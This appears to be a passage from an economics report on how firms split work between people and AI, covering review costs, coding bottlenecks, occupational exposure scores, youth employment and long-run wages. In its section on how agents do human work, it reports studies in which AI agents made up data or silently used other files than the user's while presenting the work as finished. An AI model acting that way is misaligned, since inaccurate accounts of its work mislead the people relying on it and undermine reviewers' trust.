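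The employees' 1% error rate depends on regular practice. For shipments where an error costs $100, a declaration costs $61 when an employee handles it and $6 when the AI does, so giving employees one in 50 for practice adds about $1.10 to the average cost. That seems a small amount to pay to keep people who can handle novel goods, although it's unclear how much practice they need.

Automation may also take away the parts of a job that people like. Ranjit and colleagues surveyed 202 workers and found that they linked creativity, happiness and freedom more to the tasks most open to AI than to other tasks. If employees leave because they now only check declarations, the company has to pay to replace them.

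### Complementarity within and between tasks

The cost model takes the error rates as given. *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans* (Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, 2025) explains where these rates come from by distinguishing two kinds of complementarity. Between-task complementarity means the AI is better at some tasks and people at others, so a firm gains by dividing tasks between them. Within-task complementarity means a person who receives AI advice on a task can tell good advice from bad.

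In one model, a person who would have been wrong adopts correct AI advice with probability *r*, and a person who would have been right adopts wrong advice with probability *w*. Suppose *r* is 0.6 and *w* is 0.3. The most accurate arrangement then depends on the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's. AI alone is most accurate if this ratio is above (1 − *w*) ÷ (1 − *r*), or 1.75. The person alone is most accurate if it is below *w* ÷ *r*, or 0.5. Between the two, the person with AI advice is most accurate.

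For a person who is right 80% of the time, or at odds of 4 to 1, the model gives these results.

| AI accuracy | Ratio of odds | Person with advice | Most accurate arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.25 | 88.4% | AI alone |
| 85% | 1.42 | 86.6% | Person with advice |
| 60% | 0.38 | 77.6% | Person alone |

Advice therefore helps most when the person and the AI are about equally good.

Fügener and colleagues tested the model by simulation, using data from an August 2019 experiment in which online participants sorted 100 pictures into ten classes. The AI, an image classifier from the 2010s, got 77 right. In the simulation, with enough labour for one person per picture, the best division gave the 64 easiest pictures to the AI alone, 16 to a person with AI advice and the 20 hardest to people without AI. The time saved on the easy pictures allowed about four people to work on each of the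 hardest.

Full automation raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points over one person working alone on each picture, giving people advice on every picture raised it by 11.7, and the mixture raised it by 19.5. Nearly all of the mixture's gain came from sorting the pictures and reassigning people, while the advice slightly reduced accuracy. In a second analysis, with the AI stronger than the people, full automation raised accuracy by 25.9 points and the mixture by 25.6. Because AI has improved greatly since 2019, the second analysis may be the better guide for many tasks today.

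The case for automation is even stronger when the people it frees have other work to do. The researchers represented the value of that work by adding a benefit for each automated task. In one version, where people and AI tended to find the same tasks hard, a benefit worth 10 percentage points of accuracy was enough to favor automating nearly every task.

The same reasoning applies to the freight company. If the ten minutes an employee spends on review would be worth $30 in other work, review pays only when an error costs more than $1,500, rather than $500. But the higher threshold applies only if the employee has other work to do, just as the person's comparative advantage in disputes depended on a supply of unread contracts.

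### When one step depends on another

Many jobs consist of steps that all have to go right, unlike customs declarations, where a mistake in one doesn't spoil the next. The economist Alex Imas gives the example of a cook who follows only most of the steps in a recipe (*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*). *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models such work by multiplying together the quality of each step. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

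Suppose an analyst has ten hours to research and write a report. Each hour spent on a step raises that step's quality by 10 percentage points, and the report's quality is the product of the two. If the analyst spends five hours on each step, the report's quality is 50% × 50% = 25%. If an AI does the research at 90% quality, the analyst can spend all ten hours on the writing and bring it to 100%, so the report reaches 90%. Even an AI that does the research at 40%, worse than the analyst's 50%, would raise the report's quality to 40%, because the analyst could still spend all ten hours on the writing.

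Automating the research also changes the value of the writing. Each extra point of writing quality added half a point to the report when the research was at 50%, but adds 0.9 points when the research is at 90%. Gans and Goldfarb argue that automating some steps can make the remaining ones more valuable in this way. In this example, that happens only if the AI does the research better than the analyst did.

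A firm that tested the AI only on research would reject the 40% system, even though it improves the report. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that comparing people and machines one task at a time is not enough, because automating one task changes the gain from automating others. A firm may have to automate several steps together to gain from automating any of them.

Handovers are another reason to consider steps together. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies jobs in which AI can carry out several consecutive steps as a chain. Suppose the AI does four of five steps well, and giving the third step to a person would prevent $12 worth of mistakes. The person has to take over the work and then hand it back. If each handover costs $10, the two cost $20, and the firm loses $8 by using the person. The AI should then do all five steps, even if the person has the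 comparative advantage in the third.

Their evidence fits this reasoning. AI is more likely to carry out a step if it also does a neighbouring one, and it does less of a job when the steps that suit it are scattered. Two jobs with the same number of steps suited to AI can therefore be automated to very different degrees.

### What happened when programmers wrote more code

Software development is the best place to test whether the remaining human steps become a bottleneck, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before merging it into the product.

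In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. AI adoption and use account for a roughly 1.5-fold increase, based on comparisons with colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, so the study can't show whether AI caused it.

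Reviewing didn't keep up. The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

The number of reviews with a human comment still rose by about two-thirds (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39 ≈ 1.67), about as much as the number of reviewers did. The typical reviewer kept writing roughly three such reviews a month. The company handled the rest of the extra code with AI reviews and human approvals that had no comment.

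The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. Perhaps human reviewers had been catching few serious mistakes in the kinds of changes they stopped reviewing, in which case the company was right to drop that review. But the mistakes may take longer to appear. He and colleagues point out that reversals don't capture hidden defects, outages or code that will be hard to maintain.

Programmers disagree about how much people should stay involved in code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one side that sees human review as the bottleneck and another that wants people involved and accountable at every step. The company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review code. The cost model supports neither side in general, because the right arrangement depends on how serious a mistake would be, and an error in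 a payment system is usually more serious than a button in the wrong colour.

### From more code to more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked developers' work through to finished software. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work independently brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (versions published for others to use) rose by 30%.

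To explain the difference, they model software production as a series of stages, each of which combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is 0 if a stage requires them in fixed proportions, and higher if more code can make up for less human effort. They estimate it to be 0.25.

Their estimates imply that if one stage's output grows by a factor *A* and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of (0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3). Doubling the amount of code therefore raises the next stage's output by about 43%, and the output of the stage after that by about 25%. Even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%.

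These estimates come from code-completion tools, which help only with the first stage. Agents raised output at the middle stages by more than the formula predicts, probably because they also help with those stages. The bottleneck therefore moves as AI takes on later stages, and the company that He and colleagues studied moved it further by automating much of its code review.

Human bottlenecks may not be the only reason releases rose so little. A release can contain one change or a hundred, so counting releases can miss growth in their size. The 30% figure also leaves out any contribution from independent agents, and the developers in the study adopted their tools by the end of 2025. Demand may also be a limit. New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces the researchers studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them.

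Together, the two studies are good evidence that when coding speeds up, finished work increases by less than coding speed does unless later steps speed up too. They are weaker evidence that people should keep doing those steps. For a firm with a long review queue, a tool that writes code faster may mainly lengthen the queue. The firm would do better to speed up review or decide which changes don't need it.

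### Agents and people doing the same tasks

Dividing a job's steps between people and agents requires knowing how each does the work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared recordings of 48 professionals and four AI agents doing 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents were at least 88% faster and cost 90 to 96% less, but their work was worse. They wrote programs for nearly everything, even visual tasks such as designing a logo, which people did mostly by eye.

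The most worrying errors looked like finished work. Some agents made up data, and some that couldn't read the user's files used other files instead. Such errors make review slow, because the reviewer has to trace each number to its source rather than just read the result.

Some of the professionals used AI tools themselves. Those who fitted AI into their usual way of working became 24.3% more efficient, while those who had it automate the work became 17.7% slower, largely because they spent time checking and debugging. The professionals weren't assigned to these ways of working, so differences in the tasks or the people may explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues propose giving agents the steps that a program can easily do and leaving people the steps where agents fall short.

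The agents used models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the quality gap dates from 2025. Newer models match professionals on most GDPval tasks, but in October 2026 OpenAI's agents still often needed help when doing its researchers' work. Dividing work by steps still makes sense, but a division made in 2025 probably gives people too many steps.

### Ways to arrange a team

"Human-AI teaming" covers very different arrangements. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts the teams in 53 experimental papers into five types, partly by how members depend on one another. Members may contribute separately, work one after the other, exchange work in pairs, or work together at once. Hughes and Habli question whether findings about one type apply to another. For example, an experiment in which a doctor receives advice may reveal little about a team that divides the work.

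The evidence so far suggests matching the main arrangements to tasks as follows.

| Arrangement | Task characteristics that favour it |
|---|---|
| AI decides most cases and passes some to a person | Many similar cases, with reliable signs of which are hard |
| AI prepares the work and a person approves it | Checking is much quicker than doing, and mistakes are visible in the result |
| A person does the work and AI looks for mistakes | People are accurate but get tired or miss things |
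| Both answer separately and a formula combines the answers | There is a right answer, and they make different mistakes |
| Each does different steps | Their strengths differ by step, and handovers are cheap |
| They revise the work together | The goal becomes clear only during the work, and changes are cheap |

The first arrangement works for novel cases only if something other than the AI's own confidence can identify them. A freight company, for example, can send an employee every product code it has not used before. When instructions are ambiguous, the person and the AI can work together until it is clear what the person wants, and the AI can then often finish alone. If the AI lacks local knowledge, an employee who knows the firm can write the specification and judge the result, and the AI can do the steps in between.

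Remote help for robots works only if the problem can wait, so it suits folding laundry better than cooking, where the food may burn before the operator connects.

Choosing an arrangement doesn't guarantee that people will follow it. Fortune (2026) describes a field experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 on a complex business problem. All were nominally "in the loop", but they worked in three ways. "Cyborgs" passed the work back and forth with the AI throughout, "centaurs" chose which parts to give it, and "self-automators" handed over the task and largely accepted the result. In the cost model, a self-automator is a reviewer who catches no errors, so the error rate is the same as the AI's alone even though the firm is paying for a team.

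## How much work stays with people, and what it pays

Firms' choices between automation and teaming affect how many people work in an occupation, who they are and what they earn. Economists try to anticipate these effects by estimating an occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work AI can do. An occupation with high exposure won't necessarily shrink, because people who hand some tasks to AI may become more valuable at the rest.

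### Scoring 99,157 pieces of work

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, scored nearly 900 American occupations at four stages of AI: pre-chatbot machine learning, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. They had a language model split 19,281 task descriptions from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, into 99,157 subtasks, three to six per task, and estimate how long each subtask takes.

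Three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then answered three questions about every subtask at each stage. How much of the time could AI save? Could AI complete the subtask to a professional standard without a person? Does a person keep an advantage in it? Weighted by time, the answers give three percentages for the whole task: *A* for time saved, *B* for the share AI could complete alone, and *C* for the share where people keep an advantage. The exposure score is their average, with *C* reversed:

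*E* = (*A* + *B* + (100 − *C*)) ÷ 3

For preparing a tax return, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave these ratings at the agent stage.

| Subtask | Share of time | Time AI could save | AI could complete it alone | Person keeps an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and review documents | 20% | 50% | Yes | No |
| Compute income and deductions | 25% | 60% | Yes | No |
| Enter the data | 20% | 70% | Yes | No |
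| Review the return | 15% | 65% | Yes | No |
| Talk to the client | 12% | 30% | No | Yes |
| Authorise the return | 8% | 35% | No | Yes |

Here *A* is 55, *B* is 80 and *C* is 20, so the score is (55 + 80 + 80) ÷ 3, or about 72. The two subtasks left to the person take a fifth of the time, so a preparer who did only those could handle about five times as many returns. The firm could then keep all its staff and find more clients, or keep one preparer in five, and the score would be the same in both cases.

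Average exposure rose from about 12 at the first stage to 27 with chatbots, 36 with reasoning models and 45 with agents. Computer programmers had the largest rise, 65 points, while dishwashers' exposure rose by about 9. The score averages three percentages that measure different things, so a score of 45 doesn't mean AI can do 45% of the work.

The share of working time in which people keep an advantage is also very uncertain. At the agent stage, one of the three models estimated it at 79% and another at 45%. The models ranked tasks by exposure in largely the same order, and the employment results depend mainly on that ranking.

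### What the raters were told

The question about human advantage covers four kinds: physical presence and skill, trust between people, legal or institutional authority, and tacit judgement. Raters judged whether a person does the subtask more effectively, whether law or custom requires a person, and whether the work loses its value if AI does it. Dominski and colleagues call all of this comparative advantage, but the raters didn't consider what else the person or the AI could do with the time. Only the first criterion is about ability, and it amounts to absolute advantage. The other two could keep work with people even if AI did it better.

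The instructions partly determined how each kind of advantage changes from stage to stage. Raters were told that physical advantage typically lasts longest, and that the advantage in tacit judgement shrinks as AI reasons better but may survive in unprecedented situations. They were to judge authority under current institutions. They also read a description of agents as unable to act physically, build trust or hold legal authority.

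In the tax example, the person loses their advantage in gathering, computing and reviewing once models can reason, but keeps their advantage in talking to the client and authorising the return through every stage. The loss reflects the raters' view of what reasoning models can do, while the lasting advantage is close to an assumption.

Some of the instructions are also out of date. They ruled out AI completing physical work at any stage, but by July 2026 a robot could reliably fold laundry in unfamiliar homes. They also describe the agents of 2025 and early 2026, so a stage for the models of late 2026 would presumably score higher.

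### From exposure to use

Exposure measures what AI could do, but it tracks actual use fairly well. Across 141 occupations, the rise in exposure from the first stage to the last correlates at 0.72 with the share of workers who say they use generative AI at work. The score for the machine learning that preceded chatbots doesn't correlate with that share, which is some evidence that the raters weren't just scoring occupations based on what they knew about current AI use.

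The Anthropic Economic Index measures use directly by classifying conversations with Claude. In early 2025, Handa and colleagues classified about 43% of this use as automated, where the person handed over a task, and 57% as assisted, where the person and Claude worked on it together. That split predates the wide use of agents, so it is a poor guide to late 2026. It also doesn't match the distinction between full automation and teaming, because having Claude draft a report and then correcting it counts as automated use in the index but is teaming by this report's definitions.

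An index built on one company's customers can also miss how much other people use AI. Dominski and colleagues found that Anthropic's usage index correlates at only 0.28 with what workers report in the survey.

### Fewer young workers in about as many jobs

Dominski and colleagues tested whether exposure affects employment, using the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They compared the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2023 to see whether occupations whose exposure had risen more changed differently from others with similar workforces. They report results per standard deviation of the rise in exposure. One standard deviation is about 12 points, roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computer job.

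For each standard deviation, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8%, and by about 10% among those without a college degree. Total employment fell by an estimated 2%, which could easily be chance. Workers under 30 are about a quarter of the workforce, so an 8% fall among them would reduce the total by about 2%, which matches the estimate. The number of college graduates aged 30 to 49 rose by over 4%.

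The fall seems to come from reduced hiring. If firms had laid off many young people in these occupations, unemployment among young people who had worked in them would have risen, and it didn't. The survey assigns unemployed people to their last occupation, so it doesn't count someone as an unemployed call-centre worker if no call centre ever hired them. Among graduates of all ages, however, unemployment rose by about half a percentage point.

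Average hourly pay in occupations more exposed to AI rose by about 2% per standard deviation of exposure, because the workforce had become older and better educated. Workers with the same characteristics earned no more than before. By mid-2026, AI's effect on who held these jobs was clearer than its effect on pay.

Programmers and other computer workers saw the largest rise in exposure but account for only 2% of the estimated fall in young workers, compared with 42% for office and administrative jobs. The number of young customer service representatives fell by over a fifth in three years.

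The 8% figure comes from comparisons ending in 2026, while those ending in 2025 give 3 to 5%. It measures a gap between occupations, not a share of jobs lost. About two-fifths of the estimate comes from occupations such as nursing, where exposure rose less than average and the number of young workers held up or grew. If young people who would once have joined call centres became care workers instead, youth employment would fall in one occupation and rise in the other, widening the gap without anyone being out of work.

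### AI or remote work?

Occupations exposed to AI also tend to be ones that people can do from home. Training a beginner is harder when nobody is in the office, so remote work alone could reduce the hiring of young people. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that the apparent effect of AI falls to about zero once they account for remote work.

Dominski and colleagues tested this explanation on their own data. Accounting for how much remote work had changed since 2023 made almost no difference. Accounting for how common it already was in 2023 reduced the 8% fall to between 4% and 6%, and some of those estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. Remote work could therefore explain up to half of the fall, though the tests may also remove some of AI's effect, since AI and remote work are hard to separate statistically.

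Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Leaving out computer occupations, which were shrinking after the pandemic boom, doesn't weaken the result, and the same comparison for the years before generative AI shows no fall. The fall is slightly larger with exposure scores that other researchers published in 2023, before most of these changes, so it is unlikely to come from the language models used for the ratings having data on later events. However, studies using Nordic administrative records have found little effect on young workers. An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, also reported lower employment and higher unemployment in exposed occupations overall, but neither result held up with better data and further checks.

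AI has probably reduced the hiring of young Americans for office work, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and much of the evidence comes from two quarters of 2026.

### Social skills after the persuasion study

Lists of human strengths still give social skills a large place. One of the best known is EPOCH (2024), by Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon of MIT. The letters stand for empathy, presence, opinion (including judgement and ethics), creativity, and hope (including vision and leadership). The first three overlap with the trust, physical presence and judgement that the exposure raters considered. EPOCH has no counterpart to legal authority, which isn't an ability. As with the exposure scores, a language model rated how much of each capability a task needs.

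Common measures tend to rate occupations with more social content as more exposed to AI. Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, scored 746 occupations on ten social items, such as caring for others, negotiating and resolving conflicts, and found correlations of 0.40 to 0.54 between social content and exposure on three widely used measures. Professional jobs tend to require both dealing with people and complex thinking, and the exposure measures mostly pick up the thinking. After Wong accounted for the thinking, the relationship with social content was close to zero on one measure and weak on the other two. Nurses and primary school teachers are therefore rated as highly exposed, alongside office clerks and paralegals.

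Customer service representatives score high on both exposure to AI and social content, yet they account for more than a third of the loss of young workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations. This is a problem for Wong's view, which expects the social side of a job to protect it.

The strongest evidence that AI can match people at a social skill concerns persuasion, which Frey and Osborne counted among the bottlenecks to automation in 2013. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, published in June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuasion therefore no longer belongs on a list of human strengths. Other social skills, such as comforting a bereaved relative or settling a quarrel between colleagues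 who will go on sharing an office, may be quite different.

People may also prefer to deal with a person even when an AI would do the job better. Audiences still watch human chess players, who have been weaker than computers for decades, and a patient may want bad news to come from a doctor even if a chatbot would word it more kindly. Researchers could measure how much work this preference protects, which tests of ability can't show, by telling people whether they are dealing with a person or an AI and letting them choose between the two at realistic prices.

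A preference for dealing with a human also protects human work best when the person who holds it is the buyer. A patient who pays for their own therapy can insist on a human therapist. Someone who phones an insurer may want a human just as much, but the insurer chooses and pays for whoever answers, and will consider the caller's wishes only as far as they affect its business. Likewise, if donors give more when an AI asks, a charity has little reason to care that they would rather talk to a human canvasser. This may partly explain why call centres have hired fewer young people, even though the work involves so much conversation.

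### If AI is better at everything

Even if AI eventually surpasses people at every task and most buyers don't mind who does the work, people could still have a comparative advantage in some tasks, provided that the AI's time is scarce. The person who settled disputes while the AI read contracts had this kind of advantage. Econlib argues that AI's time will be scarce, because demand for computing grows faster than its price falls. OpenAI's heavy use of AI in its own research gives this some support.

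This argument shows that people would have work to do, but that work might not pay well. No firm will pay a person more than the cost of the computing that could replace them, if the results are equally good. If a person settles a dispute in an hour and an AI could settle it equally well in 15 minutes, a firm will pay the person no more for that hour than 15 minutes of the AI's computing costs.

| Price of an hour of the AI's computing | Most a firm would pay for the person's hour |
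|---|---|
| $400 | $100 |
| $120 | $30 |
| $12 | $3 |

At $12, the person may still have the comparative advantage in disputes, but few people could live on $3 an hour. The two arguments are compatible because comparative advantage determines which work people do, while the price of computing limits what they earn from it. If computing becomes scarcer, that limit rises, so workers whom AI can replace stand to gain when computing is expensive.

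A customer's preference for people also raises the limit. If the customer will pay $20 extra for a human to settle the dispute, the most a firm would pay at the lowest price in the table rises from $3 to $23. A law that requires a person removes the limit for that work, though the work may be only a signature. Competition among people qualified to sign can still keep pay down.

How low the limit could go depends on how cheap computing becomes. The cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, and a similar fall would turn a $30 limit into 11 cents. Transistors did not shrink anywhere near 280-fold in those two years, so most of the saving must have come from elsewhere, including better models and software. Econlib doubts that the fall can continue, because going from the 48-nanometre spacing of today's transistor gates to a gate one carbon atom wide would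 be only about a 140-fold improvement. This argument isn't convincing, because the size of an atom doesn't limit improvements in models and software. However, the 280-fold fall is for a fixed level of ability, and a firm that wants to replace a skilled employee needs a much stronger model, which may use far more computing.

### Restrepo's economy without bottlenecks

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models what happens to work and wages in the long run if computing can do all economically valuable work and its supply keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. As computing expands, AI takes over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Wages approach the value of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share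 of national income approaches zero.

Labour's share of output can fall without pay falling. In this model, output eventually grows in proportion to computing, so each unit of computing keeps its value, and so does the human work it could replace. Suppose people's work adds $20 trillion a year to the economy and computing adds $40 trillion, which gives labour a third of the total. If computing's contribution grows to $1,980 trillion while people's stays the same, labour's share falls to 1%, although nobody earns less. If everyone then stopped working, output would fall by only 1%, which explains the paper's title.

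People who own no computing would gain little from this growth, so the distribution of ownership would matter far more than it does now. The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If buyers insist on a person for some services, or if some skill can't be reproduced, no amount of computing replaces that work and its pay has no such limit.

### Wong's skills that remain human

Wong builds a model on the opposite assumption. In the model, people and AI both learn from data, but AI learns from records, which don't contain what it is like to be in a situation. A teacher senses when a pupil has stopped listening, and a surgeon feels tissue resist. Wong calls skills that grow out of such experience "first-personal" and assumes that AI has none of them, however much computing it uses. This assumption is about training data and doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious.

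Each task in the model combines first-personal skill with ordinary skill learned from records. Whether an AI can do the task depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is above 1, an AI can make up for having no first-personal skill with a great deal of ordinary skill. If it is below 1, the task requires both skills, so it stays with people permanently, at any price of computing.

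In a simple example, the permanent human domain disappears if AI gets a modest substitute for first-personal experience. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a weight of 20% on first-personal skill, the standard formula for output is 1 ÷ (0.2/*H* + 0.8/*D*), where *H* is first-personal skill and *D* is skill from records. A person with 1 of each produces 1. An AI with *H* = 0 produces nothing, even if *D* is a million. But if the AI had a fifth of the person's first-personal skill (*H* = 0.2), its output would approach 1 as *D* grew, and with half the person's skill it would approach 2.5.

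Such substitutes are starting to appear. Robotics companies record the forces people apply with their hands, which is part of what a surgeon or craftsman feels. The persuasion results are also hard to reconcile with the theory, because AI persuades better than experts even though it has presumably never been persuaded itself. Either persuasion isn't one of the protected tasks, or AI can learn it from records of other people's conversations.

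Wong's evidence is suggestive at best. IKEA introduced a chatbot in 2021 that was soon resolving about 47% of customer inquiries, and it retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior design consultants, who brought in about €1.3 billion in revenue. This is a good example of people moving to new work after automation, but it doesn't show that AI can't advise on interiors. Wong also cites the 2023 experiment in which consultants with GPT-4 did worse on one task than consultants without it. Both groups could draw on the same human experience, so the result is better evidence of overreliance on AI than of what AI can never learn.

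If the assumption holds, first-personal skill should become better paid. As AI makes other things cheaper, people spend a larger share of their money on what only people can provide, and the supply of people is limited. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Wong notes that prices in healthcare, education and personal services have risen 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points a year faster than consumer goods prices since 1950. At 1 point a year, the relative price doubles in 70 years. But carers' wages may stay low despite higher prices if many people are able and willing to do the work. Wong predicts that first-personal skill will eventually pay better than ordinary cognitive skill only if the tasks reserved for people rely on it heavily enough.

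The model also assigns each task to either a person or an AI, which leaves out teaming within a task. Such teaming could let each nurse or teacher serve more people, so fewer would be needed.

### Paying people to check

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes a position between Restrepo's and Wong's. It argues that agents take over whatever can be measured, which leaves people with physical work and work whose quality is hard to measure. People would also check agents' output, because unchecked work can create liabilities. The best pay would go to those with enough tacit knowledge to audit that output. But the paper calls this advantage "strictly provisional", since agents that can simulate the consequences of an action may learn to measure risks that only experienced people can judge today.

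Demand for human checking isn't guaranteed even now. The software company that doubled its developers' output with AI had people review a smaller share of the changes, and the share of changes later reversed didn't rise. Checking may pay well mainly where a missed error is expensive and AI reviewers miss the same errors as the AI that did the work.

Firms may also run short of good checkers if they keep hiring fewer of the beginners who would have learned from ordinary cases. Experienced staff may earn more for a while because they are scarce, but fewer people will be available to replace them when they retire. A firm that pays to train beginners can then lose them to competitors.
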